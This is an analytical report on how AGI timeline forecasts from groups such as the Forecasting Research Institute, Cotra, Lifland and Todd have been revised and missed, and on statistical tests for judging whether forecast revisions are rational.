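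For this question, AGI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as an AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is unclear which definition the dates refer to.

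The medians also leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100. For the typical expert, the overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation from 50% in 2050 gives about 2057. This figure is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different experts.

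The superforecasters' headline date is 13 years earlier than their 2022 date and the experts' is four years later, but these differences don't measure revisions because the forecasts answer different questions. The 2022 dates are for a system that passes four tests, which is a lower bar than outperforming professionals in every office job, and they don't assume the system arrives before 2100.

The Bostrom question is a better comparison because it is also about whether somebody will accept that AGI exists. The superforecasters' probability rose from 20.5% by 2050 to about 40% by 2047, while the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 fell from 45.5% to about 40%. This suggests that superforecasters caught up with the experts, though at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered in 2022.

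In an earlier round, the institute also asked panelists to predict a panel's opinion, in this case what share of their colleagues would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. It reported the shares as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios, and changed its wording after critics objected. A commenter on one of the critical posts, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, defended the institute by noting that researchers often ask about other people's views to get more honest answers. The text of the June 2026 post describes the AGI question correctly, but the heading says simply that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

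The Forecasting Research Institute has one proper before-and-after measurement, from a question about AI's impact by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute asked it in mid-2025 and again nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Superforecasters' average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. New members can't explain the rise in the averages, because the same people answered both times.

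The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its panels have underestimated AI progress. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The forecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

The newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the number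 solved by any model had risen by two.

The 2026 round may repeat the pattern. Experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview was already at 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

These misses give some reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, if its caution about benchmarks extends to AGI. The institute publishes the medians without correcting for this. It hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other questions. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, has scored some of the panel's forecasts.

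| Who | Revisions | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | One, in January 2023 | Yes, for the group as a whole |
| Epoch AI, as an institute | None, because it has published no AGI date | |
| Literature review by Epoch AI | One substantive update, in 2023 | Yes: Samotsvety had published newer figures |
| Direct Approach model by Epoch AI | Four rounds of changes, July 2023 to January 2024 | Yes, but without the effect of each change on the date |
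| Erdil, personally | At least one, between 2023 and April 2025 | For the new date, but not for the change |
| Forecasting Research Institute, on AGI | None on the same question | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, on AI's impact by 2040 | One, in 2026 | Panelists' reasons, analysed separately |

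## What do forecasters say went wrong when they missed?

Several forecasters have publicly attributed their misses to errors in inputs, models and judgement. An input error is a wrong number in a sound calculation. A model error is a calculation that has the wrong form or leaves something out. A judgement error is a mistake in weighing evidence or adjusting a result. Outsiders can check an input against data, but a forecaster who admits to poor judgement usually learns only which direction to revise in, not by how much.

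### Cotra's model and algorithmic progress

In 2020, Cotra's own median for transformative AI was about 2050, close to the result of her biological anchors model. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

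Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate AI research, because the automated researchers could soon build AI that could do other jobs. She had previously pictured an AI that could do almost any remote job, especially in science. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers working ten times as fast would need one year. She also thought automated researchers might not need the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which she expected to be expensive to train.

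Her other reasons were closer to corrections. Her model had left out how growing investment speeds up research, and its estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was too low by a factor of nearly ten. Some benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters expected, although she gave this less weight. She suspected her own judgement too. A large revision would make people doubt her earlier work, which gave her a reason to move too slowly, but most of her friends believed in short timelines, which could push her the other way.

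In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers train an equally good AI with less computation. Cotra assumed a rate of about 30% a year. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 show a rate of about 200%, which means that the computation needed to train an equally good AI fell by about two-thirds each year.

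Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation developers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and found that it halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress would probably be slower for transformative AI than for a narrow test with a clear score, which researchers find easier to improve on. According to Alexander, later research showed that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, than at the frontier.

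| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, Cotra's assumption | 1.3x | 3.7x |
| Algorithmic progress, Hernandez and Brown's figure | 1.68x | 13x |
| Algorithmic progress, Epoch AI's data | 3.0x | 243x |
| Effective compute, as Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6x | About 600x |
| Effective compute, Epoch AI's data | 10.7x | About 140,000x |

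After five years, Cotra's assumption about algorithms is too low by a factor of 65. The paper's figure alone would have been too low by a factor of 18, and her downward adjustment accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.6.

For effective compute, which also includes growth in computing power, the gap between expected and actual growth over five years is a factor of about 230. However, Alexander gives 3.6x a year as both the expected growth in effective compute and the actual growth in computing power, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reruns Davidson's later model with Epoch AI's data, gives expected growth of about 2.5x a year and observed growth of 12x, a gap that compounds to a factor of about 2,500 over five years.

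Algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of Alexander's gap but only about half of the larger one, measured in logarithms so that the factors can be added. For the larger gap, cheaper chips, longer training runs and faster growth in spending must explain much more than he suggests.

A wrong growth rate also matters more than a wrong starting point. Alexander says the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Starting in 2020, constant growth of 2.5x a year would cover that by about 2050, 3.6x by about 2042, and 10.7x by about 2032. These dates are only illustrations, because the model didn't assume constant growth. By the same arithmetic, the tenfold error in 2020 prices that Cotra did correct would shift the date by only about two years.

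A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that none of the changes in Cotra's 2022 update simply raised the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Yet there were signs at the time that this assumption was weak. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned readers about it in passing, and a commenter on Cotra's update asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years when newer data suggested one every year. Even a yearly doubling gives only 32x over five years, about an eighth of what Epoch AI's data imply.

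Alexander also cites a model error that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out. Cotra used single values for quantities such as the growth in algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges, which would have given more probability to early dates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as what Alexander considers the current median.

When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches present opinion. The data show that Cotra's input was wrong, but no one can yet tell whether the corrected model is right, because AGI has not arrived.

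### Lifland and the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group started a contest on the platform Hypermind, in which paid forecasters predicted benchmark scores. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their predictions for June 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best earlier score was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, which they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. AI also improved a little faster than predicted at video recognition, but more slowly than predicted at resisting deliberately misleading images.

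Lifland, who took part, wrote in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he, like the crowd, had badly underestimated progress on both benchmarks. He said he had overlooked how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and had paid too little attention to how quickly scores on earlier language benchmarks had risen. On SuperGLUE, for example, AI passed human performance in about a year and a half.

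The second explanation is more useful because a forecaster could have applied it in 2021. A reader of Steinhardt's post gave the LAMBADA benchmark as another example. Its best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked at such cases would probably still have given a median well below 50% for MATH, but with a much wider range.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, and this may have mattered for MMLU. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety had no such limit when it forecast MATH for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

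Luck made the miss look larger. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, and the same forecasts would have scored much better if it had come out a day later.

Lifland responded by moving his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. He conceded that he had no clear way to turn a surprising score into a new date and was adjusting by intuition. He also moved his median for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached that level in 2025, eight years before even his revised date.

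Lifland's old date also rested on his tendency to discount short timelines because the people who held them were a self-selected group. Such selection is real, but a forecaster can't tell from it how much to discount, and people may also join a field because they have noticed something true about it. In 2022 Lifland concluded that he should trust his scepticism somewhat less.

### The AI Digest's survey for 2025

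A later survey partly tests that discount. The AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, recruited 421 forecasters through its newsletter and on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project jointly analysed the forecasters' predictions for the end of 2025.

Seven of the eleven questions asked for a quantity, and respondents could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About a third of respondents gave usable intervals.

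| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
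| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The other four questions concerned OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both rose. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was 30%, but that rating rose too. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could grade the forecasts about it.

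A group that leaned strongly towards short timelines did not overestimate benchmark progress overall. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who gave later dates, whose slightly better results could be due to chance. Lowering every benchmark forecast to correct for self-selection would have made the forecasts less accurate. These results don't show that the group's AGI dates are right, because someone can expect high benchmark scores and still doubt that they lead to AGI soon.

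Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the survey started from old data. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the newer figure would give about $22 billion. The old data therefore account for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half was an error of judgement, as many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew almost fivefold.

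Epoch AI's other explanations are less certain because they rely on a few dozen written rationales. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, which could explain the low Cybench forecast. But the same reasoning should have lowered all their forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings, and they did well on two of the three that count. Respondents doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training, and this more specific mistake better explains their forecast for biological risk.

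The median FrontierMath forecast looks excellent partly because two errors cancelled out. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. The analyst had expected more than 50% and thought he had given o3 too much weight. Part of the problem was that the 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%.

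### Todd's scorecard

Todd's misses, by contrast, were underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he grades the formal predictions he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Three were within his stated intervals or on course to be. The other two, on FrontierMath and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

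On FrontierMath he had predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 40.7% confirms the first score, so his 2026 forecast was too low. The later score is harder to compare because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems between the two results (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). A perfect mathematician might not have scored 94% on the original version, so some of the rise may come from the corrections.

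Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and he says it reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2 on a 15-problem set. If Todd means the same set, 53% is eight problems, 33% is five, and his forecast of 23% is between three and four. His forecast was too low by either score, but the size of the miss depends on a few problems.

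Todd gives two main reasons. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast a point halfway between them, but the faster trend continued. For example, with Greenblatt's two doubling times for time horizons, 210 and 135 days, the horizon grows about 6-fold over 18 months at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one. A forecast of 10-fold growth would be too high if the slower trend held and too low if the faster one did.

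A forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely could reasonably hedge between them. But a single number doesn't show the forecaster's belief that the result will probably be near 6 or near 17. A forecast with two peaks would have shown this and made the later result look much less surprising.

Todd's other mistake was that when a score rose from 2% to 4%, he tended to expect the next rise to add another two points. He now thinks a doubling from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If the first doubling takes a year, four more years would bring the score to 12% at two points a year, or to 64% if it kept doubling every year.

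This is a model error, and the correction works only for low scores, because another doubling from 64% would give 128%. As a score approaches the maximum, the remaining problems tend to be the hardest and the rise slows. Some respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected SWE-bench Verified to climb quickly from 72% to around 90%, as other benchmarks had done, and they overshot.

Neither mistake explains Todd's worst miss. He gave a 7% chance that by December 2027 AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated it. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights.

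### Why an explanation can fit one miss and fail on the next

Sorting the errors by kind shows that most misses had more than one cause.

| Forecast | Input | Model | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's date for transformative AI | Efficiency data from an easy task | Single growth rates instead of ranges | Lowered an estimate that was already too low |
| Lifland on MATH | | | Neglected how fast earlier benchmark scores had risen |
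| AI Digest respondents on revenue | Starting figure several months old | | Expected growth to be slower |
| Todd on FrontierMath | | Treated equal gains in points as equal progress | Split the difference between two trends |

The right correction depends on why the forecast missed, and forecasters often can't tell why from a single result. Suppose a forecaster expects a score to double every year, from 10 to 20 and then 40, but it reaches 30 after the first year. If the score is tripling every year, the next forecast should be 90. If the true starting level was 15 and the score is doubling as expected, the next forecast should be 60. If the 30 was a fluke, 40 may still be right.

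The lengthening of timelines in 2025 shows how explaining a missed forecast can go wrong. The AI 2027 team had good reasons to think its earlier dates were too soon: the gap between benchmarks and real research, the flaws titotal had found in its model, and METR's experiment with programmers. The 65% grade that the AI Futures Project published in February 2026 seemed to confirm these explanations, but by April the team was moving its dates earlier again.

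METR's experiment was sound evidence about the tools of early 2025. The slowdown it found was a correct explanation of the past, but a bad assumption to use in forecasts for 2026.

Greenblatt made a similar correction. After GPT-5, he used a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years. At 120 days, close to the later estimates, the same calculation gives less than three years. He also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he instead expected it to be considerably faster, partly because simple improvements to the software around the models could make them much more useful.

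Lessons about whole categories of questions have failed too. According to an analysis that Open Philanthropy published, forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Someone who responded by raising benchmark forecasts and lowering economic ones would have done worse on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and much worse on revenue.

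Corrections sometimes work. After his misses on MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt made new forecasts for both benchmarks for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, close to the middle. He was forecasting less than a year ahead, and his data included the previous year's jump. Forecasters who revise an AGI date after a year of poor forecasts have to apply what they learned from tests they can grade to an event many years away that nobody has observed.

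## How can one tell a justified revision from an overreaction?

Nobody can yet check whether a new AGI forecast is closer to the truth than the old one. But economists have developed tests of whether a forecaster's revisions relate to one another as they should, and these tests mostly don't require knowing the outcome.

The tests start from the martingale property, under which a rational forecaster's probability today equals the average probability they expect to hold tomorrow. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance but expects next year's models to raise their estimate to 50% on average. If they trust the judgement they will make next year, they should say 50% now.

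The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument in 2023 about the risk of an AI catastrophe. He had noticed that people who expected AI to improve still became much more worried when they tried a new model such as GPT-4. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their probability today should therefore be

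0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If forecasters say 18% today because the danger feels remote, then jump to 50% when they see the model, someone could profit from the inconsistency. Carlsmith tends to think the earlier figure is the mistaken one.

The same arithmetic limits how far an expected release can justifiably move a forecast. This person may rise from 42% to 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart, but must fall to 10% if it isn't. If a forecaster gave an event a probability of q, its happening can't justifiably multiply any of their other probabilities by more than 1/q. A release they thought 80% likely can therefore raise their chance of AGI by 2035 by at most a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%.

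The direction of a revision can still be predictable. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one in ten such waterfalls is deadly, so the chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers are therefore 80% sure they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. This is consistent because there is a 20% chance they will see the sign and lower their estimate to zero. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI risk have this shape. But the passengers expected to see no sign, so not seeing one can't justify a jump to 50%.

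Carlsmith discusses the limits of this argument. The argument assumes that the later judgement is better. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. People also don't carry a full set of conditional probabilities in their heads, and their answers can depend on which arguments they remember at the time.

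A revision can also break the martingale property and still be an improvement, because the old estimate may have been wrong. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that if such AI arrived, he would think catastrophe only about 8% likely, which on reflection he didn't believe. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By his own reasoning, he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance, but he thought it better to say "oops" than to defend the old number.

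### Why a median date can keep moving later

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but not to a median date, which most groups put in their headlines.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The median is then always 6.6 years away, because 0.9 to the power of 6.6 is about one half. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the median date has moved one year later. The forecaster was 90% sure this would happen, but had no reason to move the date in advance.

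The probability of AGI within the original four years behaves differently. It starts at 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. After one year without AGI, three years remain and the probability is 27.1%. If AGI arrives in the first year, the probability becomes 100%. The average of the two outcomes is the starting figure:

0.9 × 27.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 34.4%

The same calculation doesn't work for the median. It has a 90% chance of moving to 7.6 years from the start and a 10% chance of being replaced by an actual arrival date about half a year from the start. The average is 6.9 years, not the original median of 6.6. The calculation does work for the mean date, since 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 gives the original mean of 9.5 years. But a forecaster who thinks AGI might never arrive has no finite mean date to publish.

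A median AGI date that moves a year later every year can be fully justified. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median is then always about 6.6 years away, so the date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. An unchanged date may therefore hide a revision. If the forecaster kept the original date after one year without AGI, the median would be only 5.6 years away, which implies a yearly chance of 11.7%. The probability of AGI by the end of the original four years would now be 31%, which is lower than the original 34.4% but higher than the 27.1% that would result from keeping the yearly chance at 10%.

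As with the Metaculus dates, the fair comparison is between the new forecast and the old one adjusted for the time that has passed. This matters especially for AGI because all the forecasts so far come from years in which it didn't arrive, so the record contains the small decreases in probability but not the jump to 100% that balances them.

### How much movement is too much?

Someone who overreacts to each striking release will tend to raise their probability sharply, then lower it when the excitement fades. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) provide a way to measure this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They reason that a rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, also become more certain.

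Let p be the probability now and q the probability after the next revision. Movement is the square of the change, (q − p)². Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By the martingale property, p − q averages zero. The forecaster already knows p, so the right-hand side also averages zero, and expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds for each revision and therefore for any series of them. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so total movement up to that point should average p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

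Here are two invented forecasters who both start at 30% and end at 10%.

| Forecaster | Successive probabilities | Total movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 40%, 10%, 20%, 10% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 30%, 60%, 20%, 50%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.12 |

A shows no excess movement, while B moved about four times as much as the fall in uncertainty would suggest. But B may still be rational, because the two quantities only have to be equal on average. Even the forecaster with the constant 10% yearly chance, who makes no mistakes at all, never follows a path close to the average:

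| When AGI arrives | Chance | Total movement over the four years |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 0.43 |
| Second year | 9% | 0.54 |
| Third year | 8.1% | 0.67 |
| Fourth year | 7.3% | 0.83 |
| Later or never | 65.6% | 0.03 |

The probability-weighted average is 0.226, which matches the initial uncertainty of 0.344 × 0.656. Someone might call the forecaster stubborn after seeing only the last path, or erratic after seeing only the fourth.

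A single forecast path can rule out rational updating only by moving a great deal, never by moving too little. For a question that starts at 30%, a formula from Augenblick and Rabin implies that a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed about 2.5 at most 5% of the time. B would have to swing by 40 points more than fifteen times to exceed that.

The test is much stronger with many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement across all the paths is at least 3. If movement averages 0.226 per question, reaching that total would take about fourteen resolved questions.

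In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people whose forecasts moved too much early in the year tended to do the same later. Ordinary noise in the answers could explain this only if it were implausibly large. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

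Excess movement can come from different mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin consider someone at 20% who receives evidence four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The correct new probability is 50%. A person who overreacts by doubling the weight of the evidence goes to 80%, and one who gives the old forecast only half its proper weight goes to 67%. Psychologists call the second mistake base-rate neglect, and it would describe a forecaster who focuses on the latest AI model and gives too little weight to what they learned from earlier ones. In the paper's simulations, giving the old forecast 15% too little weight produced 66% too much movement, while giving the evidence 15% too much weight produced only 16% too much.

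A forecaster can pass the test while never noticing half of the evidence, or while updating correctly from badly mistaken assumptions. A revision that starts at exactly 50% always counts as neither too large nor too small, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero.

### Runs of revisions in the same direction

One test is whether a forecaster's revisions predict their later ones. Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) argues that if a forecast uses all available information, its revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. A forecaster who has just raised a probability by five points and expects to raise it again next month should make both changes now. A run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests underreaction, while reversals suggest overreaction.

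Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions, meaning the forecasters tended to change their numbers too slowly. They may spread a large change over several smaller ones because a large sudden change looks inconsistent.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same path. Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 55% in five equal steps. The run of increases suggests underreaction. But the forecaster has also become less certain by moving closer to 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin's measure counts as excess movement. From this path alone, an outsider couldn't tell which result was right, or whether the forecaster had received five pieces of evidence that justified the increases.

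Time passing without AGI also creates runs of revisions in the same direction. In the constant-chance example, the median date moves later every year, and the probability of AGI by the end of the original four-year period falls from 34.4% to 27.1%, 19% and then 10%, even though the forecaster isn't underreacting. Before applying Nordhaus's test, an analyst would need to subtract the change expected from the passage of time alone.

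Economists can test forecast revisions more easily because the events they study recur. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, used seven events, typically with 23 monthly forecasts for each. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposed combining several events to get a more powerful test when there are few forecasts for each. AGI is only one event. Treating "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2040" as two wouldn't help much, because the same news moves both probabilities.

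### Why averages underreact when individuals overreact

When outcomes are known, economists can check whether revisions predict errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed this approach, which estimates the equation

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If b is positive, outcomes tend to lie beyond the revised forecast in the direction of the revision, so forecasters moved too little, and if b is negative, they moved too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found pervasive evidence, in surveys of professional forecasters and other groups, that people incorporate new information into their forecasts only gradually.

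*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to individual forecasters and to the consensus, which is the average of their forecasts. Individuals typically overreacted to news, while the consensus underreacted. Both can happen at once if forecasters have different information.

Suppose a quantity will turn out to be 10 points above everyone's old forecast. Each forecaster has a private clue about the change, but the clues scatter so widely around the true figure of +10 that forecasters should move only 25% of the way towards their own clue. Instead, they overreact and move 40% of the way. Someone with a clue of +20 therefore raises their forecast by 8 points, when 5 would be right on average.

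Across the group the noise cancels out, so the average clue is +10. The average forecast rises by 4 points, and the outcome is 6 points higher than that. The consensus underreacted even though every member gave their own clue too much weight, because nobody could see how reliable the average clue was.

Averaging doesn't remove noise that all the forecasters share. If they all see the same clue of +20, with the same noise in it, the consensus rises by 8 points when it should rise by 5, the same overreaction as each member's. Much of the news about AI is public, since everyone can try a new model and read the same benchmark scores. The finding about economic forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a crowd's AGI date moves too slowly. Even in economics, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer report that the consensus sometimes overreacts.

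A test that pools all of a forecaster's revisions may also miss two opposite errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster with this habit would revise too much after a minor release and too little after a real breakthrough. The relation between a person's revisions and errors can also shift over time, as *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors* found in inflation forecasts from 24 professionals, so an estimate of b from one period may not apply to the next.

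### What AGI timelines lack

| Test | What it needs | Problem for AGI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Excess movement | Repeated probabilities for many fixed events | Many forecasters publish dates instead, and AGI is one event |
| Correlation between revisions | Many forecasts of each event, with the same definition throughout | Revisions are few and definitions change |
| Errors compared with revisions | The same, plus known outcomes | There are no outcomes |

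Publishing dates without a distribution also makes revisions hard to judge, because an outsider needs to know how wide the forecaster's distribution was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild, could be very likely for some rational forecaster. Suppose a forecaster's mean date goes from 2035 to 2045 and back. If they give even a small chance to dates centuries away, a slight change in that chance could move the mean by ten years.

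Some economic surveys ask forecasters how uncertain they are. Tracy, Clements and Rich (2024) found strong evidence that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty about an event with a fixed date shrinks as the date gets closer, as it should if they are learning. Nobody can check AGI forecasts this way, because AGI has no scheduled date. If it had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the spread of possible dates would be as wide after ten years without AGI as it was at the start.

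The tests work best on AI questions that have a fixed deadline and will be answered soon, such as a benchmark score by the end of the year. For AGI itself, an outsider can correct a new forecast for the passage of time and then work out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the rest of the change. Moving from 20% to 40%, for example, raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. The revision is justified if the new evidence was about 2.7 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by the deadline as in one where it doesn't. Reasonable people can disagree about that figure, but their disagreement will then be about the evidence on AI.

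## Did the revisions follow the evidence or the latest release?

Most published revisions didn't closely follow striking releases. In 2025, forecasts moved later largely because of new arguments and corrections to the forecasting models. The clearest exception is April 2026, when Kokotajlo lowered one of the requirements in his forecasting model because a single AI model had impressed him. The November 2026 revision responded to evidence that was new to the forecasters, but its size depends on trusting the middle of METR's very wide range.

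### Lifland's run of earlier dates

Lifland changed his AGI median ten times between 2021 and November 2026. The first five changes made it earlier, from 2060 to 2031, the next two made it later, and the last three made it earlier again. The direction could have reversed nine times and did so twice. If each reversal were decided by a coin flip, there would be two or fewer about 9% of the time (46 of 512 cases).

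So few reversals suggest that Lifland underreacted to new evidence. Someone who guessed that each of his revisions would go in the same direction as the previous one would have been right seven times out of nine.

The 9% figure depends on which changes count.

| Changes counted | Reversals | Chance of so few with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| The ten above | 2 in 9 | 9% |
| Adding the small shift of January 2026, which may be rounding | 2 in 10 | 5% |
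| Leaving out August 2026, when the reported change was for the Automated Coder (AC) | 2 in 8 | 14% |
| Also leaving out the 2021 median, which he recalled later and which was for transformative AI | 2 in 7 | 23% |

The coin-flip comparison also assumes that moves to earlier and later dates are equally likely. Eight of Lifland's ten moves were to earlier dates, which leaves little room for reversals. A random ordering of eight earlier moves and two later ones would have two reversals or fewer 22% of the time (10 of 45 possible orders). The low figure is therefore largely due to the number of earlier moves, and less to their coming in runs.

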